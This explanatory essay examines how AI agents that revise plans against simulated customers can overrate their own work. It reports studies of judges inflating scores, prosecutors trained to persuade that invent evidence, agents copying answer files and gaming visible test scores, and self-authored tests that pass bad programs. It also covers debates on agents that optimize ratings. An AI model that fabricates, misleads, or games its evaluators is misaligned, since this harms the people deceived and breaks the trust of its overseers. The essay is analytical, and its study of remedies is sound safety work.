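When the same language model writes an agent's drafts and plays the customers, the simulator's errors could do more harm, for three reasons.

The planner's first drafts may already lie in the simulator's blind spot. A model that wrongly predicts that customers will accept a price rise if the email opens with four paragraphs of thanks will tend to write such emails when planning and accept them when simulating the customer. In the earlier invented example, one draft in 1,000 fell in the blind spot, so ten drafts had a 1% chance of including one. If this error leads the planner to write such drafts one time in 20, the chance is 40%.

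The planner may also be able to guess which plans will get a good response from the simulator. It could work out how it would reply as a customer and tailor the plan to that reply before any simulated customer has commented.

The third reason is that the planner and the simulator may share a conversation. The model playing the customer has then already read why the planner put the price in the fourth paragraph, and real customers never see that reasoning. A fresh conversation would remove the reasoning but leave the model's beliefs unchanged. Using another company's model would help with mistaken beliefs only if the two models were wrong about different things.

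### One model as author and judge

Pan and colleagues ran the first direct test of this arrangement on 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a judge model scored the current version of each essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and an author model rewrote it. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 played both in another. The two roles had different instructions but the same scoring guide, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

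The researchers also varied how much history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 series of essays for each model.

The researchers compared these scores with two other sets. The first came from an "offline" judge, the same model with the same guide, which scored each essay without seeing the history or influencing later drafts. The second came from 23 people with a background in the humanities, whom the researchers hired. Each essay got ratings from three of them, and nobody rated two versions from the same series.

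With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the people's and levelled off, while the people's scores stalled and fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the people's. The gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the people's depended on the history available to the two roles.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and people, GPT-3.5 |
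|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not significant |

The scores people gave kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Scores for the other qualities levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few.

One published example illustrates how the judge's scores rose. The judge first gave an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team 5 out of 10 for detail and recommended more vivid sensory description. The author's rewrite kept the same events in the same order and mostly substituted synonyms, but the judge praised its "vivid sensory descriptions" and raised the detail score to 8. The next rewrite added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7, so some of the movement was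 noise.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. The offline judge was also the same model and should have had the same weaknesses, yet its scores didn't rise with the online judge's. In this experiment, sharing a model was not enough to inflate the scores without something in the shared history. Perhaps a judge that has asked for a change gives credit for any attempt to make it.

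The amount of history the judge saw doesn't explain the results either. A judge that saw three rounds of the conversation gave inflated scores only when the author also saw three. Pan and colleagues think a matching history leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way, but they did not test this directly. The study used only 23 essays, so a gap that wasn't statistically significant may still be real.

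The study also can't show what sharing weights (a model's parameters) contributes, because the author and judge were always the same model. The design isolates only the effect of context. A GPT-4 judge that had read GPT-3.5's whole history might have inflated its scores just as much.

GPT-4 showed less of the problem. People's scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose later. Stronger models may be less susceptible, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence for this.

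### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay study with current models and human raters, but several newer experiments test parts of it.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, kept the model the same and changed only what it had read. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts. Song measured performance by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

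| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the piece | 27.1% |
| The original request and the piece, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, so a fresh session beat a second review in the old session, but not clearly a single review there. The evidence is weak. Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified, and including it would have made all three comparisons with the fresh session significant. The study also used planted errors, which differ from a model's own mistakes. Song cites Tsui's finding that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's.

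Unlike Pan and colleagues, Alexander (2026) paired different models in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven current models wrote data science projects and graded them in all 49 writer-grader combinations, and the writer revised twice in response to the grades. Each grader saw only the submitted files and a report on whether the code ran, not the writer's reasoning.

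On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 points out of 100 higher than the other six graders did. The difference ranged from 37 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5. Both GPT-6 models also scored themselves slightly below the others' average. Models that graded themselves generously tended to grade everyone generously, so part of the 9 points is general leniency.

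Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case of a model missing its own mistake. Fifteen of its 21 first submissions received zero in their own runs because it had made up data and presented them as real, which the marking rules forbid. When all seven models graded those 21 submissions, the average score was 0 from GPT-6 Sol, 2 from Opus 5.5 and 54 from Haiku 4.5 itself.

An agent doesn't necessarily look much better when its own model plays the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-4o with customers played by various models. The agent succeeded slightly more often when GPT-4o also played the customer than when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. Replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 changed the success rate more, by nearly 9 points, although neither was the agent's own model.

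Stronger optimization can fool a judge that has no history. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers one at a time, then was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

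Zhou then showed the answers to other judges, which makes it possible to see how much of the effect depends on shared weights.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the same model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

Acceptance rose by 20 to 25 points among the Qwen models, 15 points for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma had less room to rise, but the pattern suggests that some of what the model learned worked best on Qwen models, its own family. Much of it also worked on other companies' models.

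The same thing happened without training. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked one it judged correct, its acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 percentage points, up from 20 points for a single program. The programs it picked passed the tests 29% of the time, versus 27% for a single attempt. These conditions are difficult for the judge because a model that is usually wrong produces many wrong answers to accept. The gap was small or absent on tasks where the models were usually right.

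### Mistakes that different models share

If other companies' models make the same mistakes, an agent can't avoid them by using one of those models as its simulator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

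| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people may well choose it too, and then the mistake would do less harm in a simulator of people.

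Models agreed more in their mistakes when they came from the same company or were more accurate, but which factor mattered more differed between Helm and HuggingFace. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average ones. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer and a basic architecture added 14 points, and the same difference in accuracy added 5. A company that replaces its simulator with a more accurate model from another developer may therefore get fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may overlap more with the planner's.

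Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to predicting a reaction. For résumés that people had also rated, they subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, much as *E* is the difference between predicted approval and actual value. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high as a measure of shared model error, because any quirk in the human rating affects both differences.

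Such overlap can inflate a judge's scores directly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This led judges to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company or family.

Models of a different design may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on texts that people had also judged. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. For each decision model, they took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all, and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong answer.

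| Decision model | Verdicts repeating its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected figures are well above zero because a language model that tends to score low will sometimes match a low score by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated them from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same human label. More expensive language models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors (94.8%) and somewhat fewer of the Decider's (79.8%).

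The two kinds of judge are less independent than their designs suggest. The Decider is a modified language model, and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed what data Jev was trained on. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable opinions. Of Jev's confident errors, 72 were on examples rated by several people, and those raters disagreed with one another on 62 of them. A minority opinion is less of a problem for predicting customers' reactions than a mistake no customer would make.

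Different models also tend to prefer text written by models. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. For consumer products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77–95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. Żatuchin then tested whether each model had an additional preference for its own writing. Averaged over products, research abstracts and films, that preference was 1.9 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The experiment would probably have detected a preference of 4 points or more.

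Other studies do find that models favour their own work. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which corrects for the preferences of humans and unrelated judges, found that judges favoured their own model or family in most cases. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight models, taken together, ranked their own medical conversations higher than outside judges did. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments on this bias and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better.

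A simulator's bias toward its own writing is therefore probably a smaller problem than the biases it shares with other models. If simulated customers respond better to polished, model-written prose than real customers do, the more polished a draft of the price-rise email is, the more the simulator will tend to overrate it. Much of this error would probably remain if another company's model played the customers.

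### Whether a planner can guess what its simulator likes

The best evidence against this possibility comes from an experiment on regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write high-scoring strategies under simulated rules. Some of the rules came from real laws whose loopholes legislators had since closed, and the model rediscovered many of those loopholes. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to exploit the rules or just the simulator's preferences.

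The test used 441 pairs of strategies that the planning model had written for the same task at the same stage of training. In each pair, one strategy had scored points with the simulator and the other had not. The planning model was shown both and asked which would score higher, then asked again with the order reversed.

| Position of the higher-scoring strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First | 66.0% |
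| Second | 41.5% |
| Both orders combined | 53.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The planner mostly picked whichever strategy came first and could not reliably predict which would do better in the simulator. A planner that can't make this choice between two finished plans probably can't write a new plan tailored to the simulator.

However, the planner was Qwen3-30B-A3B and the simulator was Google's Gemini-3-flash, so the test can't show how well a planner would predict a simulator that shared its weights. The simulator also worked out each score from a written description of how actions affected the situation, and the planner didn't have access to that description. A simulated customer's reply to an email may be easier to predict than the result of hidden rules.

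Liu and colleagues use the test as evidence that the model was not exploiting the simulator at all. It is weaker evidence for that claim, because selection by score can favour the simulator's errors even when the planner doesn't foresee them. A planner with a mistaken belief about customers can also write emails that the simulator overrates, and a shared conversation can change the simulator's judgement. Neither problem depends on the planner's foresight, so the result doesn't rule out either one.

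Sharing weights might not help a planner predict reactions much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. Given a record of its own past behaviour, a model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 did with the same record (0.19 against 0.28). These tests concerned general tendencies, and replies to a particular email may be easier to predict.

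*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about where such self-knowledge comes from. In one study, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which could mean they have some special access to their own workings. Other researchers argue that models are just better at predicting similar models, and that each model is most similar to itself. An agent's planner would have the same advantage under either explanation.

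A planner in a revision loop has less need to guess, because it can read the simulator's comments, whichever model writes them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimizer that raised its score by phrasing a change the way a judge preferred, without breaking any rules or adding anything of substance.

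## Whether predicted approval is the right target

A more accurate simulator brings predicted approval closer to the actual reaction, but customers can react well to an email that the company should not have sent. Three invented versions of the price-rise email go wrong in different ways.

In one case, a *wrong prediction*, the agent puts the new price in the fourth paragraph. The simulator predicts no complaints, but real customers complain when the bill arrives.

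In another, the email gives the $15 price in its first sentence and adds that new customers will pay $18, so existing ones are saving $3 a month. In fact, nobody will ever pay $18. The simulator correctly predicts that customers will be pleased, but this is *misled approval*, which depends on their never finding out that the claim is false.

The last version shows *harm to people left out*. Everything in it is true, including its promise that anyone unhappy about the rise can phone a member of staff at any hour. Customers rightly like this, but the support team, whose reactions nobody simulated, now has to cover the nights without extra pay.

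As before, *S* is the predicted approval and *V* the actual reaction. Let *I* be the approval the same people would give if they knew all the relevant facts, and let *W* be the plan's worth to everyone it affects, on the same scale. Then

*S* − *W* = (*S* − *V*) + (*V* − *I*) + (*I* − *W*).

Each version of the email has its gap in a different place. The figures are invented.

| Email | *S* | *V* | *I* | *W* |
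|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the fourth paragraph | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False $18 price | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promise of all-night support | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A perfect simulator makes *S* equal to *V* for every plan but has no effect on the other two gaps. It may even steer the agent towards them. Once burying the price stops raising the score, the agent has to find changes that actually please customers, such as the false saving.

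The company could have the simulator predict customers' reactions after a year, when some will have compared prices with friends who joined later. The false saving would then score lower. This would penalize some deception, but the revision loop would favour whichever falsehoods customers are least likely to discover.

### Training a model to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly optimization can produce approval by misleading the audience. The experiment used records of 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. It argued its case to a larger model, which played a juror and could not see the list. The argument ran for three rounds, and after each one the juror reported a probability of convicting.

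Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, with a small bonus for using the right format. The prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest and listed wrongful convictions as a harm, but neither honesty nor the defendant's innocence affected the reward.

The prediction cannot be wrong in this set-up, because the outcome is the juror's reported belief. Any harm has to come from misleading the juror or ignoring the defendant.

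The untrained 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability, which began at 0.10, by an average of 0.49. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 0.86, close to the maximum possible increase of 0.90. Training an 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised its average increase from 0.37 to 0.86.

A separate auditing step checked each game for 11 kinds of misaligned tactic. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others coerce the juror, for example by making threats or dictating what to believe. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than a quarter, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

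Training against a harder audience made the fabrication worse. The smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, who began at 50%, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. A company that tells its agent to revise until no simulated customer objects also gives it a hard audience, since the last few objectors are the most difficult to satisfy.

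The models also made up more information when persuading a buyer to view a house and when giving a patient nutrition advice, though they had not trained on either task.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which tactics the reward favoured, adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and dictating the juror's belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, but the reward gave the model no incentive to choose them over dishonest ones.

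Not all the invented claims were deliberate. The researchers asked the models whether claims the prosecutors had made up were true. One such claim, from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith over a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, was that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night. Models further into training accepted more of these claims as true. They also made more mistakes when asked while playing prosecutor than when asked separately. An agent may therefore mislead customers without recognizing that its claims are false.

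#### What reduced the misconduct

Before persuasion training, telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden cut misaligned tactics by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning on examples of honest persuasion helped more. Both benefits shrank as the models trained for persuasion. In some cases the model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning and used it anyway.

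Subtracting points for each misaligned tactic worked better, especially after fine-tuning on honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Result after 200 steps with the penalty | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in misaligned tactics, penalty only | 57% | 55% |
| Fall in misaligned tactics, honest examples first | 72% | 61% |
| Gain in persuasiveness, penalty only | 27% | 26% |
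| Gain in persuasiveness, honest examples first | 31% | 49% |

Without the penalty, persuasiveness had risen by about 76% and 132%, although those runs used different instructions and half as many steps. Much of the models' gain from unrestricted training may therefore depend on tactics the penalty discourages. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion was harder to remove.

These figures may overstate how well the remedy works. The auditor that set the penalty during training also measured the result, so the models could have learned to write falsehoods it doesn't notice. The auditor and the juror were also the same language model, given different instructions.

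As another remedy, the researchers trained the prosecutors to recognize invented claims. The prosecutors became almost perfect at this but used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that all the jurors were simulated. Simulated people often change their minds more easily than real ones, so a real jury might have rewarded fabrication less. This matters less for a revision loop, which also targets a simulated reader. The email with the false $18 price is bad whether real customers approve because it misled them or see through it and prove the prediction wrong. It's less clear how far the results apply to much larger models, since the largest prosecutor in the study had 14 billion parameters.

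An agent that revises a draft also doesn't retrain its own model, so an earlier experiment without retraining is a closer match. In February 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues reported that a language model revising its tweets to make them more engaging also made them more toxic. Toxic tweets probably harm people whose reactions aren't counted, since the readers who enjoy an insult are usually not the people it is aimed at.

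### Worlds that only look good

Stuart Armstrong made a more general argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagined an AI that is secretly malicious but can act only by showing people possible future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the people approve of a world, the plan produces exactly that world. The AI can't lie about what it shows, but it can design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible on inspection and hides terrible suffering. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI has plenty of room to hide things.

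If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it, even if no malicious AI designed it. It will then pass the inspection.

Siren worlds may be rare, because they must contain both suffering and a way to hide it. Armstrong was also concerned about *marketing worlds*, which hide nothing terrible but rank first because they impress the inspector most. A truly happy population doesn't spend its time advertising its happiness, so its world would probably rank below one whose population does. Adding checks doesn't remove the problem, since the search then selects for worlds that also pass them.

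In Armstrong's story the prediction is perfect and the inspectors really do approve, so the only failure is that their approval was misled. When a commenter objected that nobody can search through universes, Armstrong gave a more realistic case, in which people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve it. A manager who skims the simulated reactions to an email before the agent sends it is in much the same position.

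#### Does a narrower search help?

Armstrong recommended searching less widely or less hard. One commenter asked why that should help. If you divide all the worlds that pass inspection into small groups, each group will on average contain the same proportion of good ones, so searching one group instead of all of them shouldn't change the odds of picking a good world.

Armstrong replied that a single siren world is enough to ruin the search, whatever the proportion, because the search returns only the top-ranked world. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren. A random sample of 10¹⁰¹ worlds contains ten acceptable ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000. The expected number of sirens is 10⁻¹⁹, so there are almost certainly none. A sample of 10¹²² worlds contains 100 sirens on average, so the search will almost certainly return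 one.

The commenter accepted that this clarified the argument but thought it still did not explain why a world that scores extremely well should be any worse than a random world that passes inspection. If looking good and being good are unrelated among the worlds that pass, choosing the best-looking one does no harm on average.

The commenter is right that the argument, like the blind-spot example, also needs the premise that the scorer tends to overrate bad options. Another participant suggested why it might. Improving a world gets harder as the world approaches perfection, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy, so at some point deceiving the scorer becomes the easier way to get a better score.

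An email announcing a price rise has more ways to please the reader if it doesn't have to fit the facts about the price. Among emails that already seem fairly good, the best-received ones are therefore plausibly more likely to contain something untrue. This is a reason to expect the pattern, but it doesn't prove that every simulator will show it.

A commenter also doubted that asking for one good thing would sacrifice the others, because a world with a low abortion rate, for example, would probably have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answered that the world with the fewest abortions might have no conceptions, or no people. Good things that often occur together in ordinary worlds may not occur together in the world that has the most of one of them.

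A later commenter asked whether carefully modeling one's uncertainty and preferences would be enough, without limiting the search. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought that "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful".

### Wanting the outcome or wanting the rating

Armstrong worries about the search, while the AI researcher Alex Turner worries about what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner argues from four premises against building an agent that aims for a high rating from a grader, meaning anything that scores plans.

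1. The agent's aim is to find the plan that the grader rates most highly.
2. The agent can choose among an enormous number of plans.
3. The grader rates some bad plans above all the good ones.
4. The agent is capable enough to find such a plan.

A capable agent will therefore find a bad plan and carry it out, without needing to tamper with the grader. This would happen even if the grader were an idealized calculation of what Albert Einstein would conclude after long thought, because the agent would then look for plans that mislead Einstein.

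Turner thinks the second premise fails for agents with very few options, but he expects it to hold once an agent can write about three paragraphs of English. A price-rise email is about that long. On the third premise, he gave about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

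His remedy is to reject the first premise. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard. At first the two kinds of child would behave alike. As they grew cleverer, only the child who cares about evaluations would have a reason to study the mother's mistakes and exploit them.

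This second child can still make mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to stop him getting distracted. Turner agreed something like this could happen. The difference is that the child doesn't look for errors in his own judgement, because acting on them would get him less of what he wants.

Turner's follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, describes values as influences on what an agent considers and does, not as scores to maximize. For example, two students who differ in how much they care about grades and about learning can both do well at school, and neither needs a definition of success that would withstand a determined attempt to game it.

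#### The replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called the argument important but rejected the advice. In the comments on *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, he asked how the mother would get the child she wanted. She might instead get an "almost-value-child", who has learned to value difficulty and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, an agent rewarded for making diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds, if the people training it once mistook a picture for a diamond. Shah argued that a capable agent would select for something slightly wrong whether its plans were badly graded or its values were badly instilled.

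Turner answered that a grader is more fragile than a value, because a grader has to be right about every plan the agent might propose, while a value can be imperfect and still lead to good decisions. Shah disagreed with both claims. In his view, a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors, and an agent with slightly wrong values would pursue those values just as hard.

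Charles Foster pointed out that Turner's essay is about how an agent thinks, whereas Shah was asking how people could produce an agent that thinks that way. Shah accepted the distinction but argued that a comparison has to cover both, which seems right. Turner gives a good reason to prefer an agent that cares about the outcome, if developers can choose, but he doesn't show that they are more likely to succeed in building one.

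Shah also questioned the idea that realistic agents are safer because they consider only two or three plans. Some process selected those plans from all the possible ones, and it can have the same fault. Considering so few plans does protect people if the plans resemble ones already tried, or if nothing selected them strongly. But the first condition rules out very new plans, and an agent that meets the second probably isn't very capable. An agent that shows its manager three emails may have discarded hundreds of drafts first, or may have learned in training to write emails that score well.

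Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people fall for scams and invent ideologies that harm them, even though they care about real outcomes and consider few options. Turner replied that in many of these cases someone else is trying to deceive the person, but he became more concerned about how common dangerous ideas are.

Evidence on planners favours Shah's emphasis on selection. In tests by Tian and colleagues, a planner lost about half of its working plans on the Wall task, even though it had no goals of its own and no knowledge of its world model's weaknesses. A search loop can find a model's errors without wanting a high rating, though an agent that wants one may search for them more cleverly.

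### Learning from the simulator or raising its score

Turner's distinction is still useful for a revision loop, because an agent can use the same simulator in two ways. Suppose 14 of the 20 simulated customers object to the blunt first draft. Six want to know how to cancel, five say they had too little notice, and three don't want to pay more.

An agent using the simulator to learn would add a cancellation link and suggest that the company delay the price rise. It might leave the other three objections alone, since some customers will dislike any increase. An agent told to continue until nobody objects has to address those three as well. It can't cancel the rise, so it has to find wording that stops customers objecting, such as a false claim that they'll save money.

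A simple check is whether customers would still welcome a change if they knew why the agent had made it. They would still welcome the cancellation link, but not the invented $18 price. The agent could also give the simulated customers the relevant facts before asking for their reaction, which brings the score closer to *I*. But the agent might leave out facts that count against its own email, as the example of the prosecutors who came to believe their own inventions suggests.

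Neither check would protect the support team. To do that, the agent has to list the people the plan affects, including those who never receive the email, and consider how it affects each of them. Simulating the support team's reactions helps only if the team is on that list. Averaging their scores with the customers' can also hide the harm, because low scores from a few badly treated employees barely change an average that includes several thousand contented customers.

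Shah's objection applies here too. Someone has to judge whether a change helps customers or merely silences them, and if the agent makes that judgement, its own errors will affect it. An agent that keeps revising until it can justify every change to itself is still optimizing a score, with its own judgement in place of predicted approval.

#### Telling the two apart

On easy cases, both uses of the simulator produce the same email. Their designs can also look alike. To illustrate an agent that cares about diamonds, Turner wrote a short program that starts with an empty plan and keeps each change that leads to more predicted diamonds. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for a high score, and Turner admitted he was still unsure how to define the difference exactly.

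To test whether an agent uses the simulator to learn about customers or only to raise its score, a company could give the agent information that the simulator lacks. The company might tell it that real customers rarely read past the second paragraph, while the simulated ones still read everything. An agent trying to learn should then move the price nearer the top, even though its score falls, but an agent trying only to raise its score would have no reason to. The company could also offer a change that it knows raises the score without helping customers, and see whether the agent accepts it.

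Passing such a test would be limited evidence, because a capable agent might recognize the test and behave differently elsewhere. Asking the agent whether its email is misleading would be even less informative. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors could learn to identify invented evidence almost perfectly and still keep inventing it.

The loop's rule for choosing a draft is easier to inspect than the agent's motives. If the loop always sends the highest-scoring draft, even a well-intentioned agent cannot act on its doubts about the simulator. If the agent may send a lower-scoring draft but must record its reasons, the company can at least see whether it ever overrides the score.

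## Checking the final plan with an evaluator the search never used

Whichever rule a revision loop uses to choose its draft, the company can have a *held-out evaluator* judge that draft before the agent sends it. This is a person or system whose scores and comments the loop has never used. The evaluator makes mistakes too, but the search didn't choose the email because of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the simulator's, its score will be about right on average, even when the simulator's predicted approval is far too high.

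### What "held out" requires

The planner must not see the evaluator's scores or comments while it can still change the plan. Even if it sees only the scores, it can keep whatever changes raise them, and after enough rounds it will have optimized the plan against the evaluator as well as the simulator.

The agent also must not have access to the answers. In one case in Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents analysing contracts found files of earlier results in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without the files and the tools for reading them. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build a prediction model from census data and kept asking for a higher score on a test file whose answers the agents could read. The score reached 100% in all ten runs,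 while accuracy on hidden examples stayed near 81%.

Telling agents not to use the answers is a poor substitute for hiding them. An explicit warning cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3% in one test by Chen and colleagues. But in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which plants optional shortcuts in data, a similar rule lowered cheating only from 60% of runs to 54%.

Wahi's remedy for leaks is to plant a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score is a warning sign. A company could do the same by adding a simulated customer told to object to every email. If that customer stops objecting, the cause is something other than a better email.

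*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters whether an audit's scores are hidden from the agent. Agents spent ten rounds rewriting a program that plays the video game Breakout, along with their own tests of the program. In some runs, a hidden audit compared each new version with the current one and rejected the new version if it was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the version had passed. In other runs, the agent also saw the audit's scores.

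| Model | Final game score, no audit | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Without an audit, the agents' own tests scored their programs between 77% and 100%, although most played badly. The sealed audit helped every model. The case for hiding the scores is weaker, because each figure averages only three runs and the runs varied widely. Doubao's three results with the sealed audit spanned 52 points.

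### Ranking evaluators by independence

Keeping the evaluator secret prevents the planner from tailoring the email to it, but the evaluator may still make the same mistakes as the simulator. The list below roughly ranks evaluators from least to most independent.

| Evaluator | What it removes | What it may still share with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | The planner's reasoning and earlier drafts | All the model's beliefs about customers |
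| Different model, same developer | Some quirks of the particular model | Training data and methods |
| Model from another developer | More of the family resemblance | Faults common to language models |
| Sample of real people | The models' errors | Artificial conditions, such as careful reading |

A fresh context is worth having, since the history-free judge in the essay study stayed close to human scores while the judge in the loop did not. But it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Guo and colleagues prove a limit that applies here. Let α be the chance that a check rejects a good plan and β the chance that it passes a bad one. Then

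α + β ≥ 1 − *D*,

where *D* measures how differently good and bad plans look in the evidence available to the check. Precisely, take any set of possible observations and compare its probability under good plans with its probability under bad ones. *D* is the largest difference that any such set can give. If *D* is 0.1, a check that rejects only 5% of good plans must pass at least 85% of bad ones. A more careful reading of the same simulated replies can't get round this. The check needs evidence that separates honest emails from misleading ones.

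Using another developer's model may add some independence, but simulated people tend to be too agreeable whoever makes the model. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that models told to play users often accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and that agents learn to exploit this. A second simulator of that type would probably be too agreeable as well. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are right. In *BAITBENCH*, judges from three developers agreed on more than 93% of runs about whether an agent had cheated, with no significant favouritism towards their own model families, but they had also seen the hidden test scores, which made the question easier.

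Asking the evaluator a different question can add more independence than changing the model. In programming, *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a language model checking the code for exploits detected clear cases of cheating very well, and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly. For the price-rise email, an evaluator could read only the subject line and first two paragraphs, then state what the customer will pay next month. The draft with the price in the fourth paragraph would fail this test even if the evaluator and the simulator were the same model.

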